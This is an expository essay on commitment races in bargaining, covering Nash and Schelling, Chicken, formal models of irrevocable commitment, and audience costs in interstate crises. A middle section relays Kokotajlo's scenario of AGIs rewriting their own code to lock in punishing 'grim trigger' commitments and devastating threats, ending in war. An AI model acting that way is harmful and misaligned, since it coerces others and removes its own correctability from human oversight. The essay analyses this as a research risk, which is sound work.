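# Commitment races in bargaining, and why past contests are weak evidence of future strength

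## Bargaining, commitment and anti-inductive systems

In a commitment race, each bargainer gains by binding itself to a demand before it learns what the other has done, though both would do better if both waited. They may bind themselves to demands that add up to more than there is to divide, and then be unable to back down. Economists have studied parts of this problem since the 1950s, with wage talks, tariff negotiations and nuclear deterrence in mind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, raised it as a worry about advanced AI. Bargainers also use each other's past contests to guess who will give way, and that guess may be much less reliable than it seems.

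### Dividing a pie

In the simplest bargaining problem, two parties can divide a pie of size 1 however they like, provided they agree. If they fail to agree, each gets its disagreement outcome, which is nothing in the simplest case but may be a strike, a lawsuit or a war in others. A division is efficient when neither party could have more without the other having less, so every division that uses up the whole pie is efficient, whether 50-50, 70-30 or 99-1. Both parties prefer any of these to no deal, but they disagree about which to choose.

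*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) assumes two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of what the other wants. It shows that a few conditions on a reasonable solution pick out a single bargain, the one that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over not cooperating. If they are dividing a good of size 1 and each values a share in proportion to its size, the product is x(1 − x), where x is the first person's share. This peaks at x = 1/2, an even split. What each person would get without a deal affects the result even when the talks succeed. If the first person could walk away with something worth 0.2 and the second with nothing, the product becomes (x − 0.2)(1 − x), and the first person's share rises to 0.6.

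This account describes what two evenly matched bargainers should expect, but not how they reach that outcome or how one of them might gain an advantage. Schelling (1956) started from these open questions in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He observed that one bargainer concedes because it thinks the other will not, and the other holds out because it expects a concession. He wrote that "there is no resting place," because wherever they settle, at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows it.

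### Three games

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described a second way to reach a solution, by modeling the negotiation itself as a game in which each player picks its own moves. The most direct such model is the simultaneous demand game, in which each party names a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get zero.

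Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. Suppose one party demands 0.7 of a pie and the other demands 0.3. If either asks for more, it gets nothing, and if it asks for less, it gets less, so the pair is an equilibrium. Unfortunately, every other pair that adds up to exactly 1 is also an equilibrium, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.8 and 0.2, as Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics*. It is even an equilibrium for both to demand the entire pie, since neither can get anything by asking for less on its own.

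The players can also randomise. In one equilibrium that Rasmusen lists, both players mix between demands of 0.3 and 0.7. A demand of 0.3 always succeeds, while a demand of 0.7 succeeds only if the other player asks for 0.3. A player will mix only if both demands yield the same on average, which happens when the other player asks for 0.3 with probability 3/7 and 0.7 with probability 4/7. Both players then demand 0.7, and fail, in about a third of cases (4/7 × 4/7). Each player gets 0.3 on average, whereas an even split would have given each of them 0.5.

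In the ultimatum game, the parties move in turn. A proposer offers a division, and a responder accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cares only about its own money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who foresees this offers almost nothing. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* gives a solution in which the offer is one cent. Merely vowing to refuse anything under 0.4 would not help this responder, because it would still gain by accepting an offer of 0.1, and the proposer knows this. But if the responder could bind itself to the vow, and the proposer learned of this before making an offer, the proposer's best offer would be 0.4.

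In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the following payoffs, with the first driver's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In each of the two equilibria without randomising, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The driver who swerves would like to trade places, but going straight as well would turn a loss of 1 into a loss of 10. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten, so they crash in one encounter out of a hundred. Many disputes have roughly this structure, where going straight means insisting on the larger share and a crash is a damaging failure to agree.

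In Chicken, recklessness can be an advantage. If one driver will go straight no matter what, and the other knows it, the sensible driver has to swerve and the reckless one wins. This works only if the opponent is still able to back down.

### How a bargainer gains by giving up options

A sane driver can get the same advantage by speeding up until it is impossible to stop. The other driver, seeing this, must yield. Schelling's central point is that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. A commitment, in this sense, is a step that removes or penalises a party's own later options, so that others can expect the party to act as announced.

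His best-known illustration is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. He can claim that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would be better off not buying. The seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer can expect to get his price and never forfeit the $5,000.

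The trick works only if the bet is irreversible, and Schelling saw that contracts are easier to undo than they look. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. If all three can negotiate together, the bargaining starts over with one more person involved. A buyer who made the same bet with dozens of people in different towns would be harder to release.

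The seller must also be able to see and understand the commitment. A buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months is in a strong position only if the seller knows this. Otherwise the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing.

The seller also has to learn of the buyer's commitment in time. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If everyone also knows everyone else's limits, whoever speaks first wins, because the other side can only accept or walk away. He then supposed that the parties bargain by letter, with each oath binding when signed but unknown to the other side until delivered. The buyer signs at $16,000, and before that letter arrives, the seller signs at $19,000. Either commitment would have won the bargain if the other party had been slower. Together they prevent a sale, although both parties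 would have gained from any price in between. Schelling added that a party that cannot receive messages may have the advantage if the other side knows this, because news of a rival commitment cannot deter that party from making its own.

Commitments in real bargaining are usually less clear than in such thought experiments. Union officials who expect to ask for $2 an hour and be offered $1.60 may persuade their members beforehand that anything much under $2 would be a failure. The officials would then lose their jobs if they settled for much less. But neither side can be certain how firmly the members' anger binds the officials, and management may have made binding statements of its own. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most of their methods are ambiguous, and often one side has better ones than the other. How closely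 a real dispute resembles the "cross my heart" society therefore depends on facts about the parties and their institutions, which cannot be worked out from theory.

### Bluffs, threats and promises

A bluff can use the same words as a commitment, but a bluffer is still free to back down. A buyer who merely says that $16,000 is the limit can still pay $18,000 when the seller refuses, though the buyer will be somewhat embarrassed and will be doubted next time. A seller who holds out against the buyer with the $5,000 bet loses the sale. So it matters whether an opponent is bluffing, and the opponent has every reason to make a bluff look like a commitment.

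To threaten is to announce that you will do harm if the other party acts in a certain way. Sometimes the speaker would want to do the harm anyway, such as fighting back when attacked. Schelling was more interested in threats the speaker would not want to carry out, such as ramming a car that fails to yield or calling a ruinous strike over a few cents. For these, the speaker must be committed to doing the harm if the other party acts. Once such a threat has failed to deter, it no longer serves a purpose and both sides would like to undo it. They may be unable to, because each way of undoing it favours one side or the other.

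Promises are commitments made to the other party, who can release the promiser. Bargainers need them when a deal leaves someone with a reason to cheat. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to free his prisoner but needs a guarantee that the prisoner will stay silent. Both want such a guarantee, but they may not find one. A commitment to a demand, however, must be one that the opponent cannot cancel. If the house buyer had owed the $5,000 forfeit to the seller, the seller would have waived it in return for a better price.

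### Patterns that disappear when people use them

Each of these moves depends on a forecast of what the other side will do, and the natural basis for that forecast is what it did before. Whether past behavior is a good guide depends on the system. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, illustrated the difference with a coin of unknown bias that has come up heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or ten elevenths. In finance, he wrote, if everyone else saw the nine heads too, the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty.

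He meant the coin as a humorous exaggeration, with heads standing for an above-market return. Unlike a real coin flip, a price is affected by forecasts, because it comes from the trades of people who are all trying to forecast it. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Z. M. Davis explained this with the example of a share that sells for $10. If everyone thought it was going to $30, nobody would sell it for $10. It would already be trading at about $30, so the next buyer could not profit from the expected rise.

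A system is anti-inductive when a pattern in it weakens or reverses once participants notice it and act on it. Acting on the pattern can do more than eliminate the profit from it. Yudkowsky's example is mortgage defaults, which had historically seemed uncorrelated, so a large pool of mortgages looked safer than any single one. When investors believe this, they rush to buy such pools. Their money pushes down mortgage rates, more of the loans go bad, and defaults become more likely to happen together.

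By contrast, the mass of an electron stays the same when physicists measure it, publish the figure and build machines that depend on it. Announcing the date of the next eclipse likewise does not affect the moon's orbit. In systems like these, a longer record is better evidence.

However, some market patterns survive becoming widely known. Another comment under the essay objected that two shares of the same company keep closely matched prices even though everybody knows this. People can erode a pattern by acting on it only if someone stands to gain from doing so.

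It is also unclear how far the idea applies beyond finance. Yudkowsky applied it only to markets and listed human behaviour among the things ordinary induction works on. An anonymous reader disagreed, arguing that any contest against opponents who learn is anti-inductive, because those opponents can notice regularities in their own behaviour and drop them. How useful the past remains would then depend on which side learns faster. The reader gave the example of antibiotic resistance, where doctors exploit a weakness in a bacterium and the weakness becomes rarer.

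Bargaining plausibly belongs with the contests, since a party that has given way three times knows this as well as its next opponent does. This leaves the questions of why parties rush to commit themselves when they can see that clashing commitments would hurt them both, and what, if anything, the next opponent can learn from past contests.

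## Why each side wants to commit before it learns about the other

Kokotajlo's explanation of the rush to commit starts from a narrow definition of a "consequentialist" as an agent that chooses its actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives no weight to how its present options came about. If a rival has threatened it, the agent compares the expected consequences of giving in and holding out, and does not resist merely because the threat was wrong. The definition describes a way of making decisions rather than a moral theory, and Kokotajlo admits that it is somewhat fuzzy.

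Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten others whenever they expect the victim to give way without retaliating, and they yield to credible threats because, once a threat is in place, yielding usually leaves them better off than resisting. Reputation can give them a reason to resist. For example, a schoolchild who cares only about consequences will refuse to hand over lunch money if doing so would invite much more bullying. He thinks reputation solves the problem in most ordinary cases, but it may not when the stakes of a single encounter are very high.

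When two such agents meet, whichever commits first wins, as in Schelling's "cross my heart" society. The loser could have avoided losing by committing even earlier to refuse a bad offer, so each wants to commit early.

Meeting repeatedly does not necessarily remove this advantage. Kokotajlo cites the folk theorem, which implies that patient players who keep meeting can sustain a wide range of divisions as equilibria, including very lopsided ones. An early committer can try to secure the division it likes best.

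### What counts as first

Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which each agent learns about the others and makes its own choices, rather than to clock time. An agent gives way only to commitments it knows about when it chooses. When Schelling's buyer and seller bargained by letter, the buyer signed earlier, but neither went first in this sense. A party that is going to commit on Friday has already won by Monday if the other party correctly predicts the commitment that day and lowers its own demand.

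Knowing more can therefore be a disadvantage, because a party that studies its rival closely may discover a commitment to which the best response is to yield. Schelling's bargainer who cannot receive messages avoids this problem.

Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is especially strong in acausal bargaining, where agents respond to their predictions of each other's reasoning and need not communicate. If others can follow an agent's thoughts, it cannot bluff, and it always has an incentive to commit before it has thought for long. It could make many commitments at once by becoming updateless, which means acting on the policy that looked best before it received any information.

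### Two ideas of a fair share

The race is most dangerous when parties commit before learning about each other. Kokotajlo gives an example with two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Both think about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying, but they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution allows. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

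Both standards are respectable. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The alternative proposed by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky in 1975 gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

To see how the two solutions differ, suppose two farmers are dividing 120 hectares of land that neither can use without a deal. The first can work all 120 hectares, but the second has the equipment for only 60. The value each farmer gets is proportional to the land they receive, up to the area they can work. Nash's solution gives them 60 hectares each, because that split has the largest product (60 × 60 = 3,600). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first farmer 80 and the second 40, so that each gets two thirds of their maximum. The second farmer's limited equipment therefore reduces their share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky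 solution but not under Nash's.

If the first farmer insists on 80 hectares and the second insists on 60, their demands add up to 140, but only 120 are available. Each believes its own demand is fair and the other farmer is a bully. If they swapped standards, the first would ask for 60 and the second for 40, leaving 20 unclaimed. So a difference in standards leads to conflict here only when each party holds the standard that favours it. An agent that commits before it knows whom it will face cannot tell which situation it will be in, but an agent with some idea of its own position has a reason to adopt the standard that favours it.

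### Would intelligent agents be so foolish?

Kokotajlo argues that even a highly intelligent agent might fail to foresee the disaster and make a better commitment, because it has to balance two motives. It wants to learn more before doing anything drastic, but it also wants to commit while others are still learning about it. The second motive makes it commit sooner than would otherwise be best, when it may not yet be as wise as its designers.

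He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to claim a growing pot or pass it on. Both do better if the pot grows for a while, but each wants to claim it just before the other does. Similarly, agents would collectively benefit from learning about the world and each other before committing, but each has an individual reason to stop learning early.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to worry about devastating threats from AGIs, even though people make such threats fairly rarely. Humans cannot bind themselves for life at will, but an AGI might do so by changing its code. It could, for example, adopt a "grim trigger", a rule to punish a single offence forever. It may also find it easier to prove its commitment, and its victims may find it harder to retaliate. Reputation may restrain AGIs less, partly because each threat can do more damage. Brutal threats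 and costly fights do occur among humans, especially under anarchy, and the aim should be for AGIs to do better.

Humans are physically unable to make some commitments, and this can protect them. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If she had been able to make any commitment she liked, this could have ended very badly.

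These replies make the danger plausible but do not show that it is likely. Like Schelling's contracts, a change of code can fail as a commitment because the agent may be able to undo it or the rival may never learn of it.

A third objection is that an AGI that fell for the argument for committing immediately would fall for many other silly arguments like it, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but does not want to rely on it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he describes his claims as strong but weakly held. Still, he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing the disasters these races could cause.

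### A simple model of the race

A small model shows that two parties can collide without either making a mistake, contrary to what the objection about foolishness assumes. The parties simultaneously choose whether to wait or to commit to a share x of the pie, greater than one half. If both wait, they split the pie equally. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining 1 − x. If both commit, each gets −c, where c is the loss from the conflict. Each cell of the table lists the first party's payoff first.

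| | Second party waits | Second party commits |
|---|---|---|
| First party waits | ½, ½ | 1 − x, x |
| First party commits | x, 1 − x | −c, −c |

This is a version of Chicken. In two of its equilibria, one party always commits and the other always waits. But if the parties are alike and nothing identifies one as the leader, the natural equilibrium to consider is the symmetric one, in which each commits with the same probability p.

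A party that commits gets x if the other waits and −c if the other commits, which averages (1 − p)x − pc. A party that waits averages (1 − p)/2 + p(1 − x). In equilibrium these must be equal, since otherwise everyone would choose the better option. Solving for p gives

p = (x − ½)/(½ + c).

| Share demanded (x) | Cost of conflict (c) | Chance that each commits (p) | Chance of collision (p²) | Average payoff for each |
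|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 60% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 30% | 9% | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 20% | 4% | 0.44 |

Each party could have had 0.5 if both had waited. They lose little when the only possible commitment is a modest one, but when committing alone yields 0.8, they collide more than a third of the time. Both parties know these odds, and neither can do better by waiting.

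When the damage from conflict (c) is higher, the parties commit so much less often that they end up better off on average, even though each collision is worse. The average payoff is ½ − (x − ½)²/(½ + c), which approaches one half as c increases. Deterrence works this way, but it relies on both parties knowing how bad the conflict would be. If c is really 1 but they behave as if it were 0, they collide 36% of the time when x is 0.8, and each averages −0.04, which is worse than if they had never met.

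In the model, the parties cannot choose how much to demand, commitments always work and can never be undone, and neither side can learn anything about the other before it decides. The model also leaves out reputation and long conflicts that give the parties a chance to reconsider. Economists have relaxed some of these assumptions in other models, and whether rational parties still fail to agree depends heavily on which ones they relax.

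### When backing down may be costly

Crawford formalized Schelling's argument in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates the model in a slightly simpler form. Each party names a demand. If the demands clash, each party privately learns its cost of backing down, which is either zero or more than the whole pie is worth. A party with the high cost always sticks to its demand.

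Both parties then decide simultaneously whether to stick or accept. A party that sticks while the other accepts gets its full demand. If both stick, they get nothing. If both accept, each gets what the other offered plus half of what is left. Crawford instead fixed this compromise in advance, but Dutta shows that this difference does not remove the disagreement.

Suppose each party has a 40% chance of facing the high cost. An even split may look stable, but if one party demands 0.5, the other can do better by demanding 0.75:

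- In 16% of cases, neither can back down and it gets nothing.
- In 24%, only its rival can back down and it gets 0.75.
- In 24%, only it can back down and it settles for 0.5.
- In 36%, both can back down and it gets 0.625.

The party averages 0.525, slightly more than the 0.5 it could have had by asking for half. Both parties can reason this way, so the even split does not hold. Dutta shows in an earlier version of the paper that there is an equilibrium in which both demand (1 + q)/2, where q is the chance of the high cost. Here each demands 0.7, they fail to agree in 16% of cases, and each averages 0.42.

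When q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. When q is high, a clash is so likely to be final that asking for more than half may not be worthwhile, and equilibria without disagreement typically exist. Even then, Dutta finds that an equilibrium with disagreement is always possible. The players are fully rational, and each makes its demand before knowing its own revoking cost, hoping to be the only one who cannot back down.

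However, the result depends on the assumption that revoking costs are all or nothing. Dutta also considers costs that can take any value from zero to more than the pie, and assumes that both parties learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to stick. A greedy demand then has the further drawback of making the rival more likely to stick, because the rival has less to gain by conceding. If both parties always face the same cost, they never disagree in equilibrium. If their costs are independent, disagreement also disappears as long as high costs are at least as likely as they would be if every value were equally probable.

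Dutta thinks it is realistic to assume that both sides in many political disputes know how much each leader would lose by backing down, because polls and rallies soon reveal it. In a dispute over an anti-corruption bill in India, the campaigner Anna Hazare attracted unprecedented public support and so had more to lose by backing down than the government, which eventually gave way.

### When commitments always work

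Perfectly reliable commitments might be expected to make the race worse. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) models commitments that are free and can never be broken. Both parties first choose which actions to rule out, then see each other's choices and play the game with the remaining actions. A general who burns a bridge behind his troops can no longer retreat over it, but still has other decisions to make.

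Bade and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of the original game survives. When the original game is the simultaneous demand game, the even split survives, so rational players can avoid disagreement. Disagreement is still possible, though, because the equilibrium in which both players demand the entire pie also survives.

Committing to a range of actions can also achieve more than fixing a single one. Bade and colleagues find that little changes when each party must either fix one action or stay completely flexible, but many more outcomes become possible when parties can commit to ranges. Two countries undercutting each other's tax rates could use such commitments to moderate the competition without an authority to enforce a treaty. According to *Bilateral commitment* (2009), the published version of the paper, the parties in some games can reach outcomes better than every equilibrium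 of the original game, though these outcomes usually fall short of full efficiency.

Renou (2009) shows in *Commitment games* that the power to commit can also lead to an efficient outcome in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both cheated.

### How a small fee or a chance of failure changes the result

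The even split that survives in these models is fragile. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) asked whether two negotiators can fail to agree when each knows the size of the pie and that the other is rational. Their model has no hidden costs or other private information. Commitments are irrevocable, as they are for Bade and colleagues, but making one carries a small fee.

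The fee rules out the even split, because nobody will pay to commit to half when they can get half by staying flexible. Each party therefore either stays flexible or commits to taking everything. In two equilibria, one party takes the whole pie. In the symmetric equilibrium, the parties nearly always fail to agree. If the fee is 0.01 and flexible parties split the pie equally, each party commits 98% of the time, so they fail to agree 96% of the time.

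In their 2008 version, a commitment attempt may also fail. Miettinen explains the result in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), a survey chapter in a book edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman. Suppose each attempt works with probability ¾, and the fee is too small to matter except as a tie-breaker. As before, committing to half or less is pointless. Both parties know this, so each can infer that the other will commit to more than half if it commits at all.

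Any two successful commitments will then clash, regardless of their exact size, so a party that attempts to commit might as well demand the entire pie. Against a rival who is trying to take everything, a flexible party gets half the pie when the rival's attempt fails, which gives it an average of 0.125 of the pie. A party that also tries to take everything gets about 0.22 on average.

The only equilibrium is therefore for both parties to try to grab the whole pie. Both attempts succeed 56% of the time, and then neither party gets anything. If each attempt works 90% of the time, the rate of disagreement rises to 81%, and it approaches 100% as attempts become almost sure to work. Miettinen considers such nearly perfect commitment power unlikely.

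Dutta's more basic criticism is that real bargainers choose whether to back down. In the 2008 model, a party whose attempt to commit fails has to back down, and the chance of this is the same however much it demanded. If both parties can choose, each would prefer to hold firm while the other concedes. In Dutta's model with a continuous range of revoking costs, which gives parties this choice, demanding the whole pie is never an equilibrium. The prediction of extreme demands therefore seems less secure than the more general finding that rational, well-informed parties can fail to agree.

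The order in which parties learn about each other also matters. In *Threats and promises in bargaining*, Chung and Wood (2019) let one party see the other's attempt to commit before choosing its own. The first party then makes a moderate demand, leaving the second enough that a counter-threat is not worth the risk.

If attempts to commit succeed three times in four, the first party can demand up to five sixths of the pie. The second party can then expect 0.25 of the pie if it stays flexible, and no more if it tries to take everything. That is still more than the 0.22 each party can expect when both try to commit without seeing what the other does, so in this example each would rather go second than have both try at the same time.

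This benefit requires the second party to see exactly how much the first has demanded. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first move can eliminate the advantage of moving first. If the second party is already sure what the first will do, it treats a surprising observation as an error and does not react, so the first party gains nothing by moderating its demand. Miettinen notes that such noise brings back the severe conflict of the simultaneous game. This supports Kokotajlo's point about clock time, since committing early achieves little if the other side does not clearly see the commitment.

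With more than two parties, the voting rule also matters. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg model players who can declare that they will reject any proposal below some threshold. When every player has to agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, but under any majority rule, including a supermajority, every equilibrium is efficient. This is probably because a majority can pass a proposal without the most stubborn player, who then gains little from being stubborn.

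### Commitments that rarely bind

Many announced commitments are much weaker than those in the models above. In May 2015, the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras said there was no chance that his government would back down on pensions and labour issues in its talks with creditors. Two months later, he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of his red lines. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* offers an explanation for why negotiators make such statements even when hardly anyone believes them.

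In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and can try to commit to it. Each attempt has only a small chance of binding the party that makes it, and neither party knows whether the other is bound. A party that isn't bound can insist on its own price or compromise. If both compromise, they trade at a price between the two proposals.

When the chance q that an attempt to commit binds is small enough, both parties in every equilibrium without randomising attempt to commit to slightly incompatible prices, and each compromises if it is free to. For two equally matched parties dividing a pie, Tatur's conditions give the same formula for each party's demand as Dutta's, (1 + q)/2. If q is 2%, each party demands 51% of the pie, and the two rational players fail to agree only 0.04% of the time. As q approaches zero, the demands converge on the Nash solution.

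Tatur notes that negotiators often open with incompatible demands and then compromise. In 2015, the German union IG Metall demanded a 5.5% pay rise in one regional negotiation, and employers offered 2.2%. The two sides settled on 3.4%.

Even commitments that rarely bind can have a large effect on who gets what, because the division depends on how often one party's commitments bind compared with the other's. If the seller's attempts to commit bind 2% of the time and the buyer's 1%, the seller gets about two thirds of the gains from trade, assuming both care only about the price and are equally good at haggling. So each party has a reason to make its commitments more reliable than its rival's. If both improve by the same proportion, neither gains an advantage, and they are more likely to end up unable to compromise.

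## How public claims harden and escalate

In most of the models above, each party sticks to its demand or gives way, and the game ends almost immediately. Real disputes can continue for weeks or years after both sides have publicly stated incompatible claims, and backing down may become harder in the meantime. Political scientists and economists often model such disputes as wars of attrition, in which waiting hurts both sides and whichever holds out longer gets the prize.

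### When backing down costs more every week

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) applied this idea to crises between states. At every moment in the model, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, where escalating just means letting the confrontation continue. A leader who backs down loses the prize and also pays an audience cost, a penalty from onlookers for making a public claim and then abandoning it. This cost grows as the confrontation goes on.

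*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) restates the model in a form that simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose two leaders would each lose 10 by fighting a war. The first runs a democracy, where the audience cost rises by 2 a week, and the second runs an autocracy, where it rises by 1. After five weeks, the first leader would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, and from then on prefers to fight. The second reaches that point after ten weeks. If both know these figures, the second gives way on the first day, because the first will become committed to fighting sooner and waiting would only add to the second's audience cost.

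A crisis can drag on only if the leaders are uncertain about something. Fearon assumes that each leader knows their own cost of war but not the other's. Leaders who would find war very costly drop out, so the longer a rival stays in, the more willing to fight they are likely to be. If both stay in, audience costs eventually become so high that neither will back down, and war follows.

Suppose this point comes after four weeks in the example, when backing down would cost the first leader 8 and the second 4. Each leader then stands firm only if war would cost it less than backing down. If each leader's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, the first stands firm 40% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Both stand firm, and so go to war, in 8% of crises.

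In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, which he suggests usually favours democracies. Visible differences in military strength, or in how much each side cares about the prize, have no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, because leaders have already considered them in deciding whether to start one. The model also implies that crises between democracies should escalate in fewer steps than crises between autocracies, since each side can show its intentions more quickly.

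However, the same mechanism can create a new reason to fight. If both leaders become locked in before either learns how resolved the other is, they may go to war over something that neither would originally have thought worth a war. Escalation in this model works like a slow commitment race, in which each side has a reason to continue in the hope that the other will give way before both are locked in.

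### Do audiences punish empty threats?

Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, estimated how backing down after a threat affects an American president's support, compared with every other way of handling the crisis. In some circumstances the penalty can be so large that, as in the lock-in Fearon described, a president is sure to prefer fighting a war the country will not win.

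In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) doubt that public threats often trap leaders. They reviewed crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of leaders suffering simply for failing to carry out a threat. One reason they give is that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a commitment the threatener did not already have. Another reason is that leaders who want to retreat can often find an excuse. For example, the Reagan administration dropped a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there after all.

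Voters also seem to care more about whether a policy is good than about whether the leader has been consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Voters care about national honour, but they may feel humiliated by a retreat whether or not their leader made a threat first. Finally, autocrats may not understand the politics of the country threatening them, in which case they will not be impressed that its voters could punish their leader for backing down.

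Britain's confrontation with France at Fashoda on the Nile in 1898 shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published hard-line diplomatic letters, which apparently made it harder for him to back down. But the public was furious with France before he published anything, and members of his cabinet were already pressing him to stand firm.

Defenders of audience costs reply that the evidence is missing because the mechanism works. If leaders expect a severe penalty for bluffing, they will only make threats they are willing to carry out, and historians will seldom see anyone suffer the penalty. Some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. Snyder and Borghard think this argument is overstated, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and researchers can study what happened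 to them.

In a survey experiment by Michael Tomz, respondents strongly disapproved of hypothetical leaders who made a threat and then backed down, often calling them inconsistent or incompetent. Snyder and Borghard object that a survey draws attention to the broken threat, which news coverage may not do. In a similar experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, respondents disapproved much less when the president could point to new information that justified backing down.

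The other approach is to infer the hidden costs from what countries do. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) treats each country's audience cost as an unknown number in a model of repeated crises, and estimates it from how often countries start disputes, stand firm, back down and escalate. Repetition matters because a country may accept a large penalty today if it expects a lasting peace in return, but not if it expects another dispute soon. The estimates can only be as good as the model, which assumes that leaders foresee these consequences.

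Snyder and Borghard's evidence counts heavily against the claim that audience costs usually decide crises, but it does not rule out lock-in. A leader who would lose office by retreating is just as stuck if the voters wanted a fight all along. Still, Snyder and Borghard find that leaders prefer vague threats, which suggests that most leaders see the danger of committing themselves too soon. They argue that unnecessary wars would be far more frequent if leaders followed Schelling's advice and locked themselves in before learning more about the opponent.

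### When a larger demand strengthens the rival

In Fearon's model, the penalty for backing down depends on how long the confrontation has lasted. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024), it depends on how much a party concedes. As in Dutta's 2011 model, the parties name demands and, if these clash, each decides whether to stick to its own or accept the other's. But here a party that accepts incurs a penalty that grows with the amount it concedes. If both stick, they start again in the next round, when the same pie is worth slightly less to them.

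Suppose the penalty is twice the amount conceded, and one party has asked for half the pie. If its rival asks for 0.6, the party can accept 0.4, a concession of 0.1. The penalty leaves it with 0.2, which it may well prefer to a long delay. If the rival asks for 0.8 instead, accepting 0.2 would bring a penalty of 0.6 and a net loss of 0.4, so the party will certainly stick to its demand. The rival's larger demand has therefore strengthened the party's commitment. Schelling's buyer could choose how firmly to bind himself, but here the strength of the commitment also depends on what the opponent demands.

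Neither party backs down in the equilibria that Dutta studies. A party that expected to concede would have done better to ask for the smaller share at the start and avoid the penalty for backing down. Every round therefore ends either with demands that add up to exactly the whole pie or with both parties sticking to incompatible demands.

Two parties agree at once if they know each other well enough to avoid any course when both would prefer another that they are prepared to follow. If they are also equally patient, and the first incurs a penalty of k₁ per unit conceded and the second k₂, the second party's share divided by the first's must lie between k₂/(1 + k₁) and (1 + k₂)/k₁.

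| First party's penalty (k₁) | Second party's penalty (k₂) | First party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 40% to 60% |
| 9 | 9 | 47% to 53% |
| 4 | 2 | 57% to 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 66% to 67% |

A party gains from having a higher penalty than its rival, as Schelling would have expected. When both penalties are very high, their ratio almost completely determines the result. A party whose penalty is twice its rival's then gets close to two thirds of the pie, much like the party in Tatur's model whose commitments bind twice as often. Patience also helps, because a patient party loses less if both stick to their claims.

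Parties who do not know each other well may fail to agree at first. Dutta considers bargainers whose behaviour can depend on which round they are in but not on the details of earlier offers. They may open with demands so extreme that neither would gain by accommodating the other, then soften them until they reach a deal. With penalties of 2 on each side and a pie that loses a tenth of its value each round, the delay can last up to six rounds, by which point the pie is worth only 53% of its original value.

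The delay cannot last much longer because a long expected wait makes conceding now more attractive. Either party could then trim its demand a little and the other would accept. Neither side learns anything about the other by waiting, since both know all the facts from the start. They wait only because each expects the other to remain unreasonable until a certain round.

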